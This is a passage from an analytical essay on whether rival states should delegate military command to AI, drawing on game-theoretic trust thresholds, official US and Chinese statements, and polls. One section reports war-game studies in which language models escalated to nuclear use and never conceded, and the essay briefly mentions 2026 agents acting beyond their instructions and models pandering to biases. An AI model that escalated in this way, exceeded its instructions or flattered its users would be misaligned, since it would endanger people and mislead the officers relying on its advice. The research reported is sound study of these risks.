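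A shortage of people has the same effect more slowly. ARI notes that American combatant commands, the military's regional and functional headquarters, now receive more sensor data than their staffs can sort. Companies also keep releasing better models, and an army may adopt them simply because they are for sale. Military services compete for money too, so an air force may run an impressive AI project mainly to protect its budget from the navy.

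| Why B uses more AI in command | If A visibly holds back | If A speeds up | Where A would expect to find the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of A | B slows, after a delay | B speeds up, most of all in the functions where A did | Warning, air defence and the forces that face A |
| Ambition | B carries on, or speeds up to use its advantage | B carries on, unless the prize now looks out of reach | Planning for the attacks B would need to make |
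| Causes unrelated to A | No change | No change | Wherever jamming, vacancies, new products or budgets lead, including forces far from A |

A state in the last row fits badly into the game of restraint, where it counts as an exploiting state even if it does not want to exploit anyone. Threats will not stop its build-up, and reassurance will not slow it.

### Glaser's test

In *Fear factor*, a Foreign Affairs essay, Glaser (2024) contrasts insecure states, which arm because they feel threatened, with greedy ones, which want to change the status quo out of nationalism, ideology, a desire for status or a leader's ambitions. His account implies a test of whether B is insecure or greedy: if B became certain that A wanted only its own safety, B would keep competing only if it were greedy.

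Nobody can give B that certainty. A can only reduce one thing that B has cause to fear and that B can see, then watch what B does. B's satellites will show A moving its missiles back from the strait. But B will not notice if A quietly gives its officers back the power to approve every order, so A would learn nothing from B's failure to slow down.

In a hypothetical example, before examining the evidence, state A assigns a 40 per cent probability to fear as the cause of its rival's build-up, 20 per cent to ambition and 40 per cent to unrelated causes.

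| What A sees | How likely this is under fear / ambition / unrelated causes (%) | Fear afterwards (%) | Ambition afterwards (%) | Unrelated causes afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B speeds up after A speeds up | 80 / 60 / 50 | 50 | 19 | 31 |
| B slows after A visibly pulls back | 50 / 10 / 10 | 77 | 8 | 15 |
| B does not slow after A visibly pulls back | 50 / 90 / 90 | 27 | 24 | 49 |

Governments usually have only the evidence in the first row. It raises the probability that B is acting out of fear from just 40 to 50 per cent, because B might well have sped up anyway when every army is buying AI. A learns much more by pulling back and watching whether B slows, although a frightened B may not slow if it suspects a trick or cannot cancel its contracts. Neither result helps A tell ambition from unrelated causes, since the odds between the two stay at one to two in the last two rows.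 To do that, A has to look at where B installs the software.

Many states are mixed cases, which would behave aggressively even if they were sure of a rival's peaceful intentions and behave worse when they are afraid. In the Foreign Affairs essay, Glaser thinks this is probably true of America's main rivals today. Glaser thinks restraint alone would probably be too risky with such a state, because weakness would tempt it, but the stronger deterrent needed also adds to its fear. If A pulled back, a mixed B might slow its build-up a little and then continue. A would be wrong to conclude from the slowdown that B was harmless, or from the continued build-up that B had never been afraid.

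A state may build more forces than its defence seems to need because it is frightened and wants a margin of safety, not because it is greedy. Glaser's example is the Obama administration's "pivot to Asia", which moved more American forces to the region as China's conventional forces grew. China thought the United States already had enough forces there for its stated purposes, and saw the move as hostile.

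### What the Pentagon gives as its reasons

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, issued a six-page memorandum setting out an AI strategy for the entire American military (Department of War, 2026). It names no rival country. It uses "adversaries" twice, "the enemy" once, "race" five times and "dominance" six times.

Hegseth's reasons include building on an American lead over adversaries and staying ahead of those with AI of their own. He also cites commercial supply, describing a race fuelled by American private companies, and complains about bureaucratic barriers left over from older technology. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably an AI system does what its users intend. He does not claim that any adversary has handed command to software. He also does not mention human control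 of decisions, and a Chinese analyst could easily read that omission as deliberate. The strategy's classified annex may cover either subject.

Other statements from the department support the same reading. According to New Kerala's *US Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure Military Dominance*, Hegseth told an audience in Texas that America needed dominance in military AI so that no adversary could exploit the technology. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, has argued the department used too little AI in the past and should use more, for efficiency as well as fighting.

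Some rules in the Department of War memorandum would push American commanders to adopt AI even if China gave it up. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding, and each system's continued funding will depend largely on how much people use it. Commanders who want to protect their budgets therefore have to adopt AI. Every military department and combatant command also had 30 days to name at least three projects to follow the seven leading ones, and the newest commercial models are supposed to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. These rules would have to change before Chinese restraint could affect American headquarters.

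Agent Network, one of the seven leading projects, directly concerns command. It is meant to develop AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to striking targets. It is unclear from the description whether the agents would only advise people or make decisions themselves.

### What Beijing gives as its reasons

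Chinese officials refer to the United States more openly. Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, made the fullest recent statement in an article on AI published on 13 September 2026 in a magazine run by China's internet regulator. He opens by describing AI as "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers", without naming any of them, and by calling for self-reliance, with security as the baseline (Cowhig's English translation, 2026).

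Much of Chen's article is about other dangers. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists political rumours, cyberattacks, foreign espionage, leaks of data to foreign AI products and restrictions that "some countries" place on technology. Military affairs come last in its list of the areas AI affects. Bloomberg's reporters, in Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), thought Chen saw the risks mainly as matters of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. So rivalry with the United States is one of several reasons for Chen to want more control over AI, and a minister whose job is to protect the Communist Party would want it in any case.

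Chen is specific about war, though. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, quotes his claim that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle". He said it had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran. Dima (2026), in *Șeful serviciilor secrete din China se teme că AI poate amenința puterea*, relays the Guardian's report that Chen expected the state with the more precise targeting algorithms to be able to seize the initiative. Chen also named two American AI models as threats to China's cybersecurity, according to Dima. None of these accounts reports a claim that American commanders have handed their decisions to software.

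The Iran war had already impressed Chen in April, when he wrote that it showed AI fusing intelligence, supporting decisions and recognising targets. He wanted China's national security work to move from reacting towards "early warning, rapid response, and proactive shaping". A briefing by the consultancy Trivium China (2026) concluded that the war was making Beijing feel more urgency about military AI. But Chen runs a civilian intelligence service, and the armed forces have their own plans. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, writes that Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization", the Chinese military's word for building AI into its forces. Xi made that call at the party congress of October 2017, more than eight years before Hegseth's strategy. But the Pentagon started Project Maven, its best-known AI programme for analysing drone footage,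 in the same year, so the dates alone cannot establish who was reacting to whom.

On 11 March 2026, a reporter asked China's defence ministry about American use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. The ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, warned against letting AI influence decisions about war too much and letting algorithms hold the power of life and death. This was the closest any Chinese official came to accusing the United States of delegating military decisions to AI. Jiang called for people to stay in charge, but did not say that China would have to respond by automating.

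Chinese scholars also use the language of the security dilemma. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao finds many of its features in US-Chinese competition over AI, including mutual suspicion, fear and uncertainty about intentions. In Fudan Development Institute's *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Jiang Tianjiao warned that the American drive to put AI into US forces could stimulate a global arms race. American officials could quote either scholar as evidence that China is afraid, but Jiang's account also blames Washington, which suits Beijing.

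### Reading both sets of reasons

Both governments were advancing military AI throughout 2025 and 2026, so the evidence resembles the first row of the table of invented numbers. Neither yet knows how the other would respond to visible restraint.

Chen's use of the Iran war shows that even the available evidence is hard to interpret. He may have been frightened by what American forces could do, or he could equally have learned from it, as an army learns from any war in which a new weapon works. If China were acting out of fear, it would relax when the United States became less threatening, but it would keep using a technique it had adopted because it was useful, and it would have learned just as much by watching a friendly state.

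The United States seems to be motivated by a wish to stay ahead and by pressures at home, with rivals in the background. President Trump has been more direct than the strategy, warning that broad restraints could hand China an advantage, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. China's stated reasons include more fear of the United States, but also a long-standing programme and the party's concern for its own power. Public statements are poor evidence of motive, though, because ministers may mention a threat to get funding or leave it out to look confident. Counting how often each side names the other therefore measures what officials think is useful to say, rather than their motives.

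Taiwan makes the diagnosis even harder. In the Foreign Affairs essay, Glaser argues that the Pacific and nuclear weapons should leave the United States and China with little to fear from each other at home. But he does not consider Taiwan a security dilemma in the strict sense, since the two governments disagree about what the status quo should be and whether force may change it. Even purely defensive weapons there would worry Beijing, because they might encourage Taiwan to declare independence. If he is right, American restraint over AI in command would remove only part of China's reason to automate. An adviser in Washington who expected restraint to remove all of it might wrongly take China's continued automation as proof that China had never been afraid.

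### A competition in adoption

Scharre, who with Horowitz had called talk of an AI arms race overblown, has since emphasized how well armed forces use the technology. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared AI to the tank and the aeroplane, where working out how to use the machine mattered more than having it first. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), he blames slow adoption on bureaucracy, purchasing procedures and military cultures that resist change, and calls it a fallacy to blame ethical rules. He expects the transformation to take decades.

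Perry World House also thinks that armed forces absorb AI slowly, and that they usually gain an advantage more by working a new capability into their training, doctrine and routines than by inventing it. If absorption takes years, an estimate that B will have automated its command by next summer deserves some scepticism, and A probably has time to pull back visibly and watch before it decides. Slow absorption would also mean that copying B's delegation would do A little good until A's staff had learned to work with the software.

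The argument from slow adoption has limits, because states can compete over adoption as anxiously as over missiles. Hegseth's strategy measures how fast units deploy AI because he regards speed as decisive. Scharre himself told 80,000 Hours that he feared an "arms race in speed", and in the CNAS essay he describes how it might start. One side sends swarms of drones too numerous for people to track, the other uses more autonomy against them, and both end up with more machine activity than anyone can supervise. Such a spiral could happen within a competition over adoption.

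Slow absorption is also better evidence of when the software will arrive than of what will happen afterwards. Teaching an army to plan with AI may take ten years, but a tired staff that already has the system can stop checking its proposals within a week. ARI reports that AI helped the United States find targets in Iran faster than people alone could have, and that it was unclear whether analysts could properly assess the system's recommendations. Any loss of judgement among those analysts did not require pressure from a rival.

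### What the polls can show

Surveys of the American public come closest to directly testing whether a rival's programme makes people want one of their own. Brookings, a Washington think tank, asked the question in 2018. Gallup asked a similar question in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit, and Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports the results. The Gallup poll's sample size and dates come from Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*.

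| Poll | Sample | Support (%) | Oppose (%) | Support if others are developing them (%) | Oppose if others are developing them (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings, 19–21 August 2018 | 2,000 adult internet users | 30 | 39 | 45 | 25 |
| Gallup, 25 April–5 May 2025 | 3,128 adults | 39 | 48 | 53 | 32 |

Brookings asked whether "AI technologies" should "be developed for warfare", then repeated the question with the condition "if we know adversaries already are developing them". Gallup asked about AI-enabled autonomous weapons for use in conflicts with other countries, then about the same weapons if other nations developed them first. Strong support doubled under that condition, from 12 to 25 per cent, according to Axios. Because the questions and samples differ, the polls cannot show that support rose between 2018 and 2025. However, the shift between each poll's two questions was similar,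 at 15 points for Brookings and 14 for Gallup.

Both polls ask people to suppose that they know what the rival is doing, which an adviser in A cannot know. Neither poll asks about command, and someone who wants an autonomous weapon because the enemy has one might still want a human general.

A 2025 preprint, *AI on the Battlefield?*, tested the effect of such news more carefully, in a survey experiment with 2,500 Americans. Information that rivals were already developing lethal autonomous weapons raised support for these weapons, and so did information that allies were. The preprint interprets its results as showing that worries about security can override opposition to such weapons. Few Americans fear an attack by their allies, however, so the effect of news about allies suggests that people may also find a weapon more acceptable, or more useful, when other countries they respect are building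 it. Although competition from other countries raised support for the weapons, it had no effect on support for international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, came closer to the question of human control. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. These ranged from software that helps people decide to software that acts by itself, with and without lethal force. Support fell as automation rose, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. People who thought AI beneficial in general were the most supportive, followed by people with hawkish views on foreign policy. Jungherr and colleagues had expected people who saw AI as risky to oppose military uses, but those people were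 slightly more likely to support them. The researchers suggest that some of them think their own country cannot do without a technology this dangerous. That would resemble the fear in the first explanation, but the survey measured attitudes at one moment, so it cannot show what caused them.

Given these results, a government that announces a rival's programme can expect more support for its own, which gives it a reason to announce one. A government that wants limits can admit that the rival is competing without losing support for them. But the polls are very little guide to how commanders would act, because commanders have secret intelligence, careers to protect and experience of machines that fail. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that senior American officers strongly believe people should stay in the loop, because they know such systems get things wrong. Officers also take the blame if a war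 goes badly. Nobody has asked a comparable sample of generals what they would do if they learned that the other side had automated. Voters also would not find out quickly if their own officers had stopped checking the machine's proposals.

### Has any state delegated command because its rival had?

The American strategy, the Chinese statements, and the work of Glaser, Scharre, ARI and Perry World House document no case of a state giving AI effective command because it believed a rival had done so. Robert Work's question about competitors who "go to Terminators", which Scharre quotes, is hypothetical. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared a strike on its leadership, and there was no American automation for it to copy. Since the 1980s, warships and air-defence batteries have had modes that fire automatically once people switch them on, but these exist because incoming missiles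 are fast, and they would be needed even if a human had ordered the launch.

The lack of an established case should only somewhat lower an adviser's confidence that a spiral of delegation is under way. A headquarters that had delegated out of fear would probably hide it, as Moscow hid Perimeter, and the present build-up is recent. To establish a case, a historian would need to find an intelligence estimate that the rival had delegated, a later decision that relied on that estimate, and a change in who could approve orders. Without evidence of that change, the other two would show only that a government had bought software out of fear, not that it had delegated control.

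### Two ways to misread a build-up

An adviser can treat every rival programme as a reaction to his own country. This assumption is flattering, and it leads him to expect too much from restraint. Suppose A cancels a command system in the belief that B will follow. B is automating because jamming cuts its army off from the capital, so it continues. A's government then decides that B must be greedy after all, and adopts a harsher policy than it would have chosen if it had never made the gesture. A should first have asked what B would do if A did not exist.

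The opposite mistake is to assume that a rival's programme is never a reaction. People who know that their own intentions are defensive make it easily, as Acheson's answer to the Senate showed. Glaser's Foreign Affairs essay gives the example of missiles carrying several nuclear warheads, which the United States and the Soviet Union both deployed in search of safety. The Soviet ones made American land-based missiles more vulnerable and alarmed Washington, and Glaser thinks both countries would have been safer if neither had deployed multiple-warhead missiles.

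Even if B is reacting to A, its build-up may be either sensible or foolish. Glaser's *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* asks whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself, given its situation. If B's airfields are so close to A's missiles that faster command makes B safer, warnings about spirals will not persuade B's generals, and A would have to change something about its missiles. If B's forces could survive even if B responded slowly, B is harming itself by automating, and its own officers may be willing to say so.

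## Responses other than automating command in return

Suppose A's analysts think B may well have delegated command to AI, and A's planners want to do the same because A's officers are slow. Whatever is driving B's build-up, an adviser should first ask which steps in A's command process take the most time.

In a hypothetical case, state A takes 40 minutes to get from the first radar report to an order. The staff spends 15 minutes sorting reports and ten drafting options, the commander takes ten to decide, and sending the order takes five. Software could do the sorting and drafting in three minutes, so the order would go out after 18 minutes and the commander would still have ten to decide. If the software also made the decision, the order would go out after eight. Automating the staff work would therefore save 22 minutes and leave the decision to the commander, while automating the decision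 would save only ten more.

### Five responses

Instead of delegating command to match its rival B, state A could automate only narrow local defence, such as the interceptors around an airfield, or use AI to speed up advice while officers decide. It could harden and disperse its forces and communications, so that a slow decision does less harm. Or it could develop and test automated command without putting it into service.

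| Response | Loss if B has delegated | Added accident risk | Time to an order | What B sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match B | Smallest, if speed was the problem | Highest, since one error can move many units | 8 minutes | Faster orders, which confirm its fears |
| Automate narrow local defence | Smaller where the danger is a first salvo | Limited to what the battery can hit | Seconds for interceptors, 40 minutes for the rest | New interceptors, which could also shield an attacker |
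| Speed up advice | Smaller | Bad advice that officers fail to catch | 18 minutes | Faster orders, much as if A had delegated |
| Harden and disperse | Smaller, because forces survive a slow start | None from software | 40 minutes | Shelters, moving launchers, spare radio links |
| Test without fielding | Unchanged until A switches the system on | Low while it is off | 40 minutes, then 8 | Trials and purchases, if it detects them |

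Automating command in return gives A the fastest orders, but they may still come too late to save its aircraft. If B's missiles can reach A's two airfields in six minutes, aircraft that get their orders after eight minutes will still be on the ground. A would then have given up human control without fixing the weakness that made it nervous. The hurried testing that Horowitz and Scharre warned about would also increase its risk of accidents.

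Narrow defence deals with those six minutes directly, and its mistakes stay local. In 2003, during the Iraq war, American Patriot batteries misidentified a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 as missiles and shot them down, killing three aircrew, but no other unit moved in response. Narrow defence can still be the first of the small steps that hide a spiral. Once the interceptors work, commanders will want to automate strikes on B's launchers before they fire, which would mean attacking B's territory. A can slow this down by connecting the automatic system only to interceptors, so that extending it requires new wiring as well as a change of settings.

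Faster advice goes wrong when A's commander starts approving it automatically. At first he uses all ten minutes. After 200 sound proposals he reads only the summary, and his superiors praise him for finishing an exercise early. A year later A's orders go out in nine minutes, though no rule has changed. The advice may also lean towards whatever the commander already fears. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, warns that AI systems readily pander to human biases in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays commissioned by RAND and Perry World House. Shanahan expects that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence behind a recommendation. He wants American leaders to require, at a minimum, that staff disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear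 planning. A could also make officers write down their own estimate before they see the machine's, and set a minimum time for decisions that could start or widen a war.

Two RAND essays on the race to advanced AI make a general case for resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, whether or not it wins the race. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. For a headquarters, resilience means spreading aircraft across more airfields, using mobile launchers, and having several ways to send an order, so that A can still command its forces after 40 minutes.

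AI could make dispersal less effective if it learned to track mobile launchers and submarines reliably. In his essay for the RAND collection, James Fearon expects countermeasures such as decoys, random movement and systems with no network connection to prevent that. Dispersed units that lose contact with the capital need advance permission to act alone, which keeps a person in charge, but that person may be a frightened captain rather than someone in the government.

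Hardening can also look like preparation to strike first, because a state planning an attack would want its forces to survive the reply. American planners drew that conclusion from the Soviet leaders' shelters. If A moves its launchers every week, B learns what is normal, but launchers that leave their bases for the first time during a crisis could convince B that war is coming. A can also leave out anything that would mainly help it attack, such as fuel depots near the strait.

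If A tests automated command without fielding it and later gets proof that B has delegated, A can switch on a system it already understands within weeks, instead of starting a programme that takes years. Testing is also the only one of the five responses that would let A learn how often its own software goes wrong. That is worth knowing before the system can reach real forces, because AI agents under test in 2026 repeatedly acted beyond their instructions. But to B, tested automation looks like preparation to switch it on, and B has to treat a system that A could activate in an hour as already in service. B has more reason to relax if A would need three months because it has not built the links to its forces, but A is then less protected if B does delegate. A would also be most tempted to switch the system on in the middle of a crisis, when nobody could check it calmly.

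### Two responses and the trust threshold

The trust threshold, the lowest probability of B's restraint at which restraint is still worthwhile for A, quantifies this comparison. Suppose A is at its most exposed, with all its aircraft on two airfields, so that its payoff is -3 if it is the only restrained side. Suppose also that automating would bring an expected accident loss of 0.4 and that the other payoffs are the same as in the earlier game. Faster advice raises the -3 to -1.5. Hardening raises it to -0.5 but takes 0.2 off A's payoff whatever B does.

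| What A does instead of automating | A's gain from automating if B has delegated | A's loss from automating if B has not | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers decide as now | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.65 |
| AI speeds up advice | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.44 |
| Harden and disperse | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.20 |

Suppose A's analysts put the probability of B's restraint between 0.6 and 0.9. If A's officers keep working as they do now, that range is too wide to settle whether A should automate command. If A gives its officers faster advice or hardens its forces, it should keep human control at any probability in that range, even though it has learned nothing new about B.

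A slide into automatic approval reduces the benefit of restraint without changing the threshold. Suppose there is an even chance that A's officers would approve whatever the software proposed in a real crisis. Then half of what A calls restraint is delegation, and both numbers in the advice row halve. The threshold stays at 0.44, but holding back is worth half as much. If B restrains with probability 0.8, advice that officers really weigh leaves A 0.9 better off than automating. That advantage falls to 0.45 with the even chance of automatic approval, and to zero if officers would always approve.

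Hardening could fail by alarming B. If the digging lowered the probability of B's restraint from 0.8 to 0.3, A should still not automate, because 0.3 is above the 0.20 threshold. But A's average payoff would be about 0.05, compared with 1.0 if it had never dug and B had stayed calm. A therefore has a strong reason to harden slowly and in ways that B can interpret.

### What AI models have done in simulated crises

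Matching and faster advice both depend on how AI systems behave in a crisis, which researchers have had to study in simulations. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), language models ran invented countries in war games. Most models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

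In *AI Arms and Influence*, a study from King's College London, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. Each turn, both sides predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They moved simultaneously and had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

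At least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or higher in 95 per cent of the games. Payne counts this as nuclear use, but two of the higher options are threats, so the share of games with an actual strike may be lower. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and a model deliberately chose it only once. In the other two cases GPT-5.2 picked a less extreme option, and a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes escalating nuclear moves raised it to all-out war. Eight of the 30 options were concessions or withdrawals, and no model used any of them, even when it was losing.

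Deadlines changed how GPT-5.2 played. Without one, it reached the level of nuclear use in one game out of six and lost all four of its games against the other models. With one, it reached that level in all eight games and won six. The deadlines meant that whoever was behind when the game ended had lost, but they did not shorten the time for thinking. Still, the result matters to an adviser because a model that seemed cautious stopped being so when waiting meant defeat, and planners who want to match B will probably say that waiting means defeat for A.

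Payne's design pushes towards escalation. The side that escalates further gains territory, and enough territory wins the game, so the rules give players little reward for conceding. In one scenario, both sides were told that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". The study has no human players for comparison, and Payne says 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding. All three companies have since released newer models. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that every game was in English, and found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

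*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found far less nuclear use. It gave eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. On the 76 crisis scenarios, each model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, and either a threat or use in 8 to 23 per cent, depending on the model. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the choice of models cannot be the only reason for the difference. The benchmark has no opponent, score or deadline, and "no escalation" is always one of five possible answers.

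Part of the difference also comes from what each source counts. Payne reports the share of games in which nuclear use occurred at least once, while the benchmark reports the share of single answers. If each side independently chose nuclear use 2 per cent of the time, it would occur in 36 per cent of two-player games lasting 11 turns. A command system that makes many decisions in a crisis needs a far lower error rate per decision than a single test can establish.

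Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. On the crisis scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the questions, and for 24 per cent it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who consulted such a system once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice. If A uses AI for advice, its software should run each question several times and show the officer how much the answers differ. But consistent answers do not prove good judgement, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

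Neither study shows whether people would have done better. Jensen and colleagues and Payne both cite a 2024 war game by Max Lamparth and others, which compared language models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. This is the right kind of comparison, but the models it tested are now several generations old.

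### Restraint for a state's own sake

Keeping humans in control benefits A even if B does not do the same, because it protects A from accidents with its own system. Once A expects to lose as much from those accidents as from a slow start, it can keep humans in control without trusting B. An exposed A is far from that point, but hardening brings it within reach. Hardening reduces A's loss to 0.7 if B has delegated, so an expected accident loss of 0.7 is enough, for example a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that does 70 units of damage. It then does not matter that B cannot verify A's restraint, because A is not holding back in exchange for anything.

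Keeping people in charge also lets a government change its aims during a war. If A's officers control its ships, the government can decide on the second day that the strait is not worth more fighting, and telephone B to say so. If a system had authority to act alone, somebody would have to regain control of it first.

B may attack because it thinks A is slow, and Payne's games give this worry some support. In the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 was so predictably cautious that its opponents learned they could escalate safely. But its weakness was what it decided rather than how fast it decided, and a human-run headquarters can decide to be firm. B is deterred when it believes that A's forces will survive and that A's leaders will use them. Hardening strengthens the belief that they will survive, while delegating command to AI does not if the aircraft are still on two airfields.

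The critic's objection to the accident figure is stronger. Nobody has measured the figure, so an adviser who already favours human control can always choose one large enough to win the argument. A testing programme would at least limit that choice.

### If machines judge better than frightened people

The case for restraint has rested on the assumption that software adds more mistakes than it prevents, which may not remain true. Rendall and colleagues report the argument that very capable AI could be less prone than people to the emotions and cognitive limits that distort decisions, so fewer wars would start through misperception. Fear and fatigue impair officers' judgement, and software does not get tired.

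Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, makes a related argument in the RAND collection. She thinks crises escalate mostly because governments misread each other, and that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason and plan across many fields, could help leaders forecast how a rival would understand a move. Rivals could also share the assumptions behind their simulations. Her system would warn leaders about consequences "rather than acquiring targets or controlling weapons", so her argument supports using AI for faster and better advice, not automating command to match a rival. She also expects governments to have a moderate ability to observe each other's progress in AI. Such observation is much harder inside a headquarters.

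Payne's games offer a small test of her hope. The models often predicted their opponents' moves well, and Claude came close about two thirds of the time. But they failed badly when an opponent under pressure abandoned its usual pattern. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of not following through just before GPT-5.2 made an extreme nuclear move. Forecasts based on a rival's past conduct are least reliable when the rival faces something new, as it would in a war over the strait.

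Fear may also help prevent escalation. One possible explanation Payne gives for his results is that the models lack the dread that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Rendall and colleagues add that AI short of superintelligence may miss things people grasp intuitively, may inherit its designers' biases, and can be manipulated by an enemy. Some of these faults may disappear as models improve, but manipulation may remain a problem because the enemy's models will improve too.

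But suppose they mostly do disappear. For the hardened A, the table changes only the expected loss from its own system, net of the human mistakes the system would prevent.

| Net expected loss from A's own system | Threshold for keeping human control |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.47 |
| -0.4 (it prevents more harm than it causes) | 0.73 |
| -0.8 | 1 |

At the top A should hold back whatever B does. When the machine is no more dangerous than the officers, A should hold back only if it thinks B is almost as likely to keep people in control as not. At -0.8 A would automate even if it were sure that B kept people in control. Better software would also make a delegated B more dangerous, which makes it worse to be the only restrained side. If that outcome fell from -0.5 to -1.5 for the hardened A, while the net loss from its own system was zero, the probability of B's restraint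 that A needs before holding back would rise from 0.47 to 0.68. Whether restraint serves A's own interest therefore depends on the current technology, and an adviser should recalculate as the technology changes.

The relevant comparison is between a machine alone and officers who have its advice. If the software is usually right and officers usually follow it, A already gets most of the benefit of automation. Delegation would help only when officers would have wrongly overruled the machine or taken too long, and it would do harm when they would have rightly stopped it. A could estimate both effects by giving the same planted crises to the software alone, to officers alone and to officers with the software. Jensen and colleagues want expert answers to their own scenarios as a baseline, but they expect experts to disagree sharply, so even a good trial might not produce agreement on which did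 best.

Forecasts of when this question will become urgent differ widely. In 2025, Kreps put full artificial general intelligence 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do nearly every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. Neither forecast covers judgement about war. A may also still place some value on human control however accurate AI becomes, because its government may think that people should decide what their soldiers die for.

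### When matching is right

Matching can be the right choice. Suppose A is still exposed and its intelligence service has strong evidence that B has delegated, so that the chance of restraint is only 0.2. A's average payoff is then -2.0 if its officers continue as they are, -0.8 with faster advice, and -0.2 with either hardening or matching. Matching is better than hardening if accidents reduce A's payoff by less than the 0.4 assumed here. It is also better if war is likely before A can finish hardening by building shelters and spreading out its aircraft.

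A small state with its capital near the border may have nowhere to disperse to. It may also want to convince an enemy that retaliation is certain. Payne cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. That could help a weak state deter an invasion, provided the invader knows about the system and believes it works. Having less human control also makes a false alarm far more dangerous.

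Before recommending that A match B's delegation, an adviser should be able to show that the delegation gives B a real advantage in speed, as Perimeter did not, and that A's own orders would arrive in time to save the forces at risk. The adviser should also have considered what narrow defence, faster advice and hardening could do together, since A can adopt all three. If a gap of a few minutes remains and A would lose the war in it, A could delegate only the decisions that have to be made in those minutes, under an authority that lapses on a set date unless the government renews it.

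## Reassuring a rival that cannot check

State A may keep its officers in charge for its own reasons and still want state B to believe that it does. If B automates out of fear, it becomes a faster opponent whose system could start a war by mistake. A's assurances do little to raise B's trust, because a state that planned to exploit B would offer the same ones. To reassure B, A has to act in ways that such a state would be less likely to.

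### A small first step

Andrew Kydd, whose game supplied the payoffs for the trust threshold, found in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. In his two-round model, two states that are suspicious of each other choose at the same time, learn from what the other did, and then choose again.

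Suppose that A and B each decide this year whether officers or software will command their patrols at the northern end of the strait, and next year make the same choice for their whole command. Next year's payoffs are those of the original game. A security-seeking state gets 2 from mutual restraint and 1 from automating alone, while an exploiting state gets 1 from mutual restraint and 2 from automating alone. This year's payoffs are the same numbers multiplied by k, the size of the first step. If k is 0.5, a state that keeps officers in command of its northern patrols while its rival automates loses 0.5.

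Let t be the trust each state has in the other, and suppose it is below 1/2, so that neither would hold back if the big decision came first. Both states treat the patrols as a test. Each will regard the other as security-seeking if it leaves officers in command of them, and as exploiting if it automates them. The test works only if the two kinds of state behave differently.

If a security-seeking A holds back, then with probability t its rival does too, and A gets 2k this year and 2 next year. Otherwise A loses k, learns what it is facing, and automates next year for 0. If A automates the patrols, it gets k with probability t and nothing next year, because B no longer trusts it. The two averages are

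holding back: t(2k + 2) - (1 - t)k

automating: tk

Holding back is better when k is below 2t / (1 - 2t).

An exploiting A that automates the patrols gets 2k with probability t, and nothing next year. It could also pretend, by leaving officers in command this year and betraying B next year. The averages are now

pretending: t(k + 2) - (1 - t)k

automating: 2tk

Automating is better when k is above 2t, so only security-seeking states hold back when the first step is larger than 2t and smaller than 2t / (1 - 2t). When t is 0.2, this range runs from 0.4 to 0.67 times the importance of the main decision. The table checks one value inside the range and one on each side of it.

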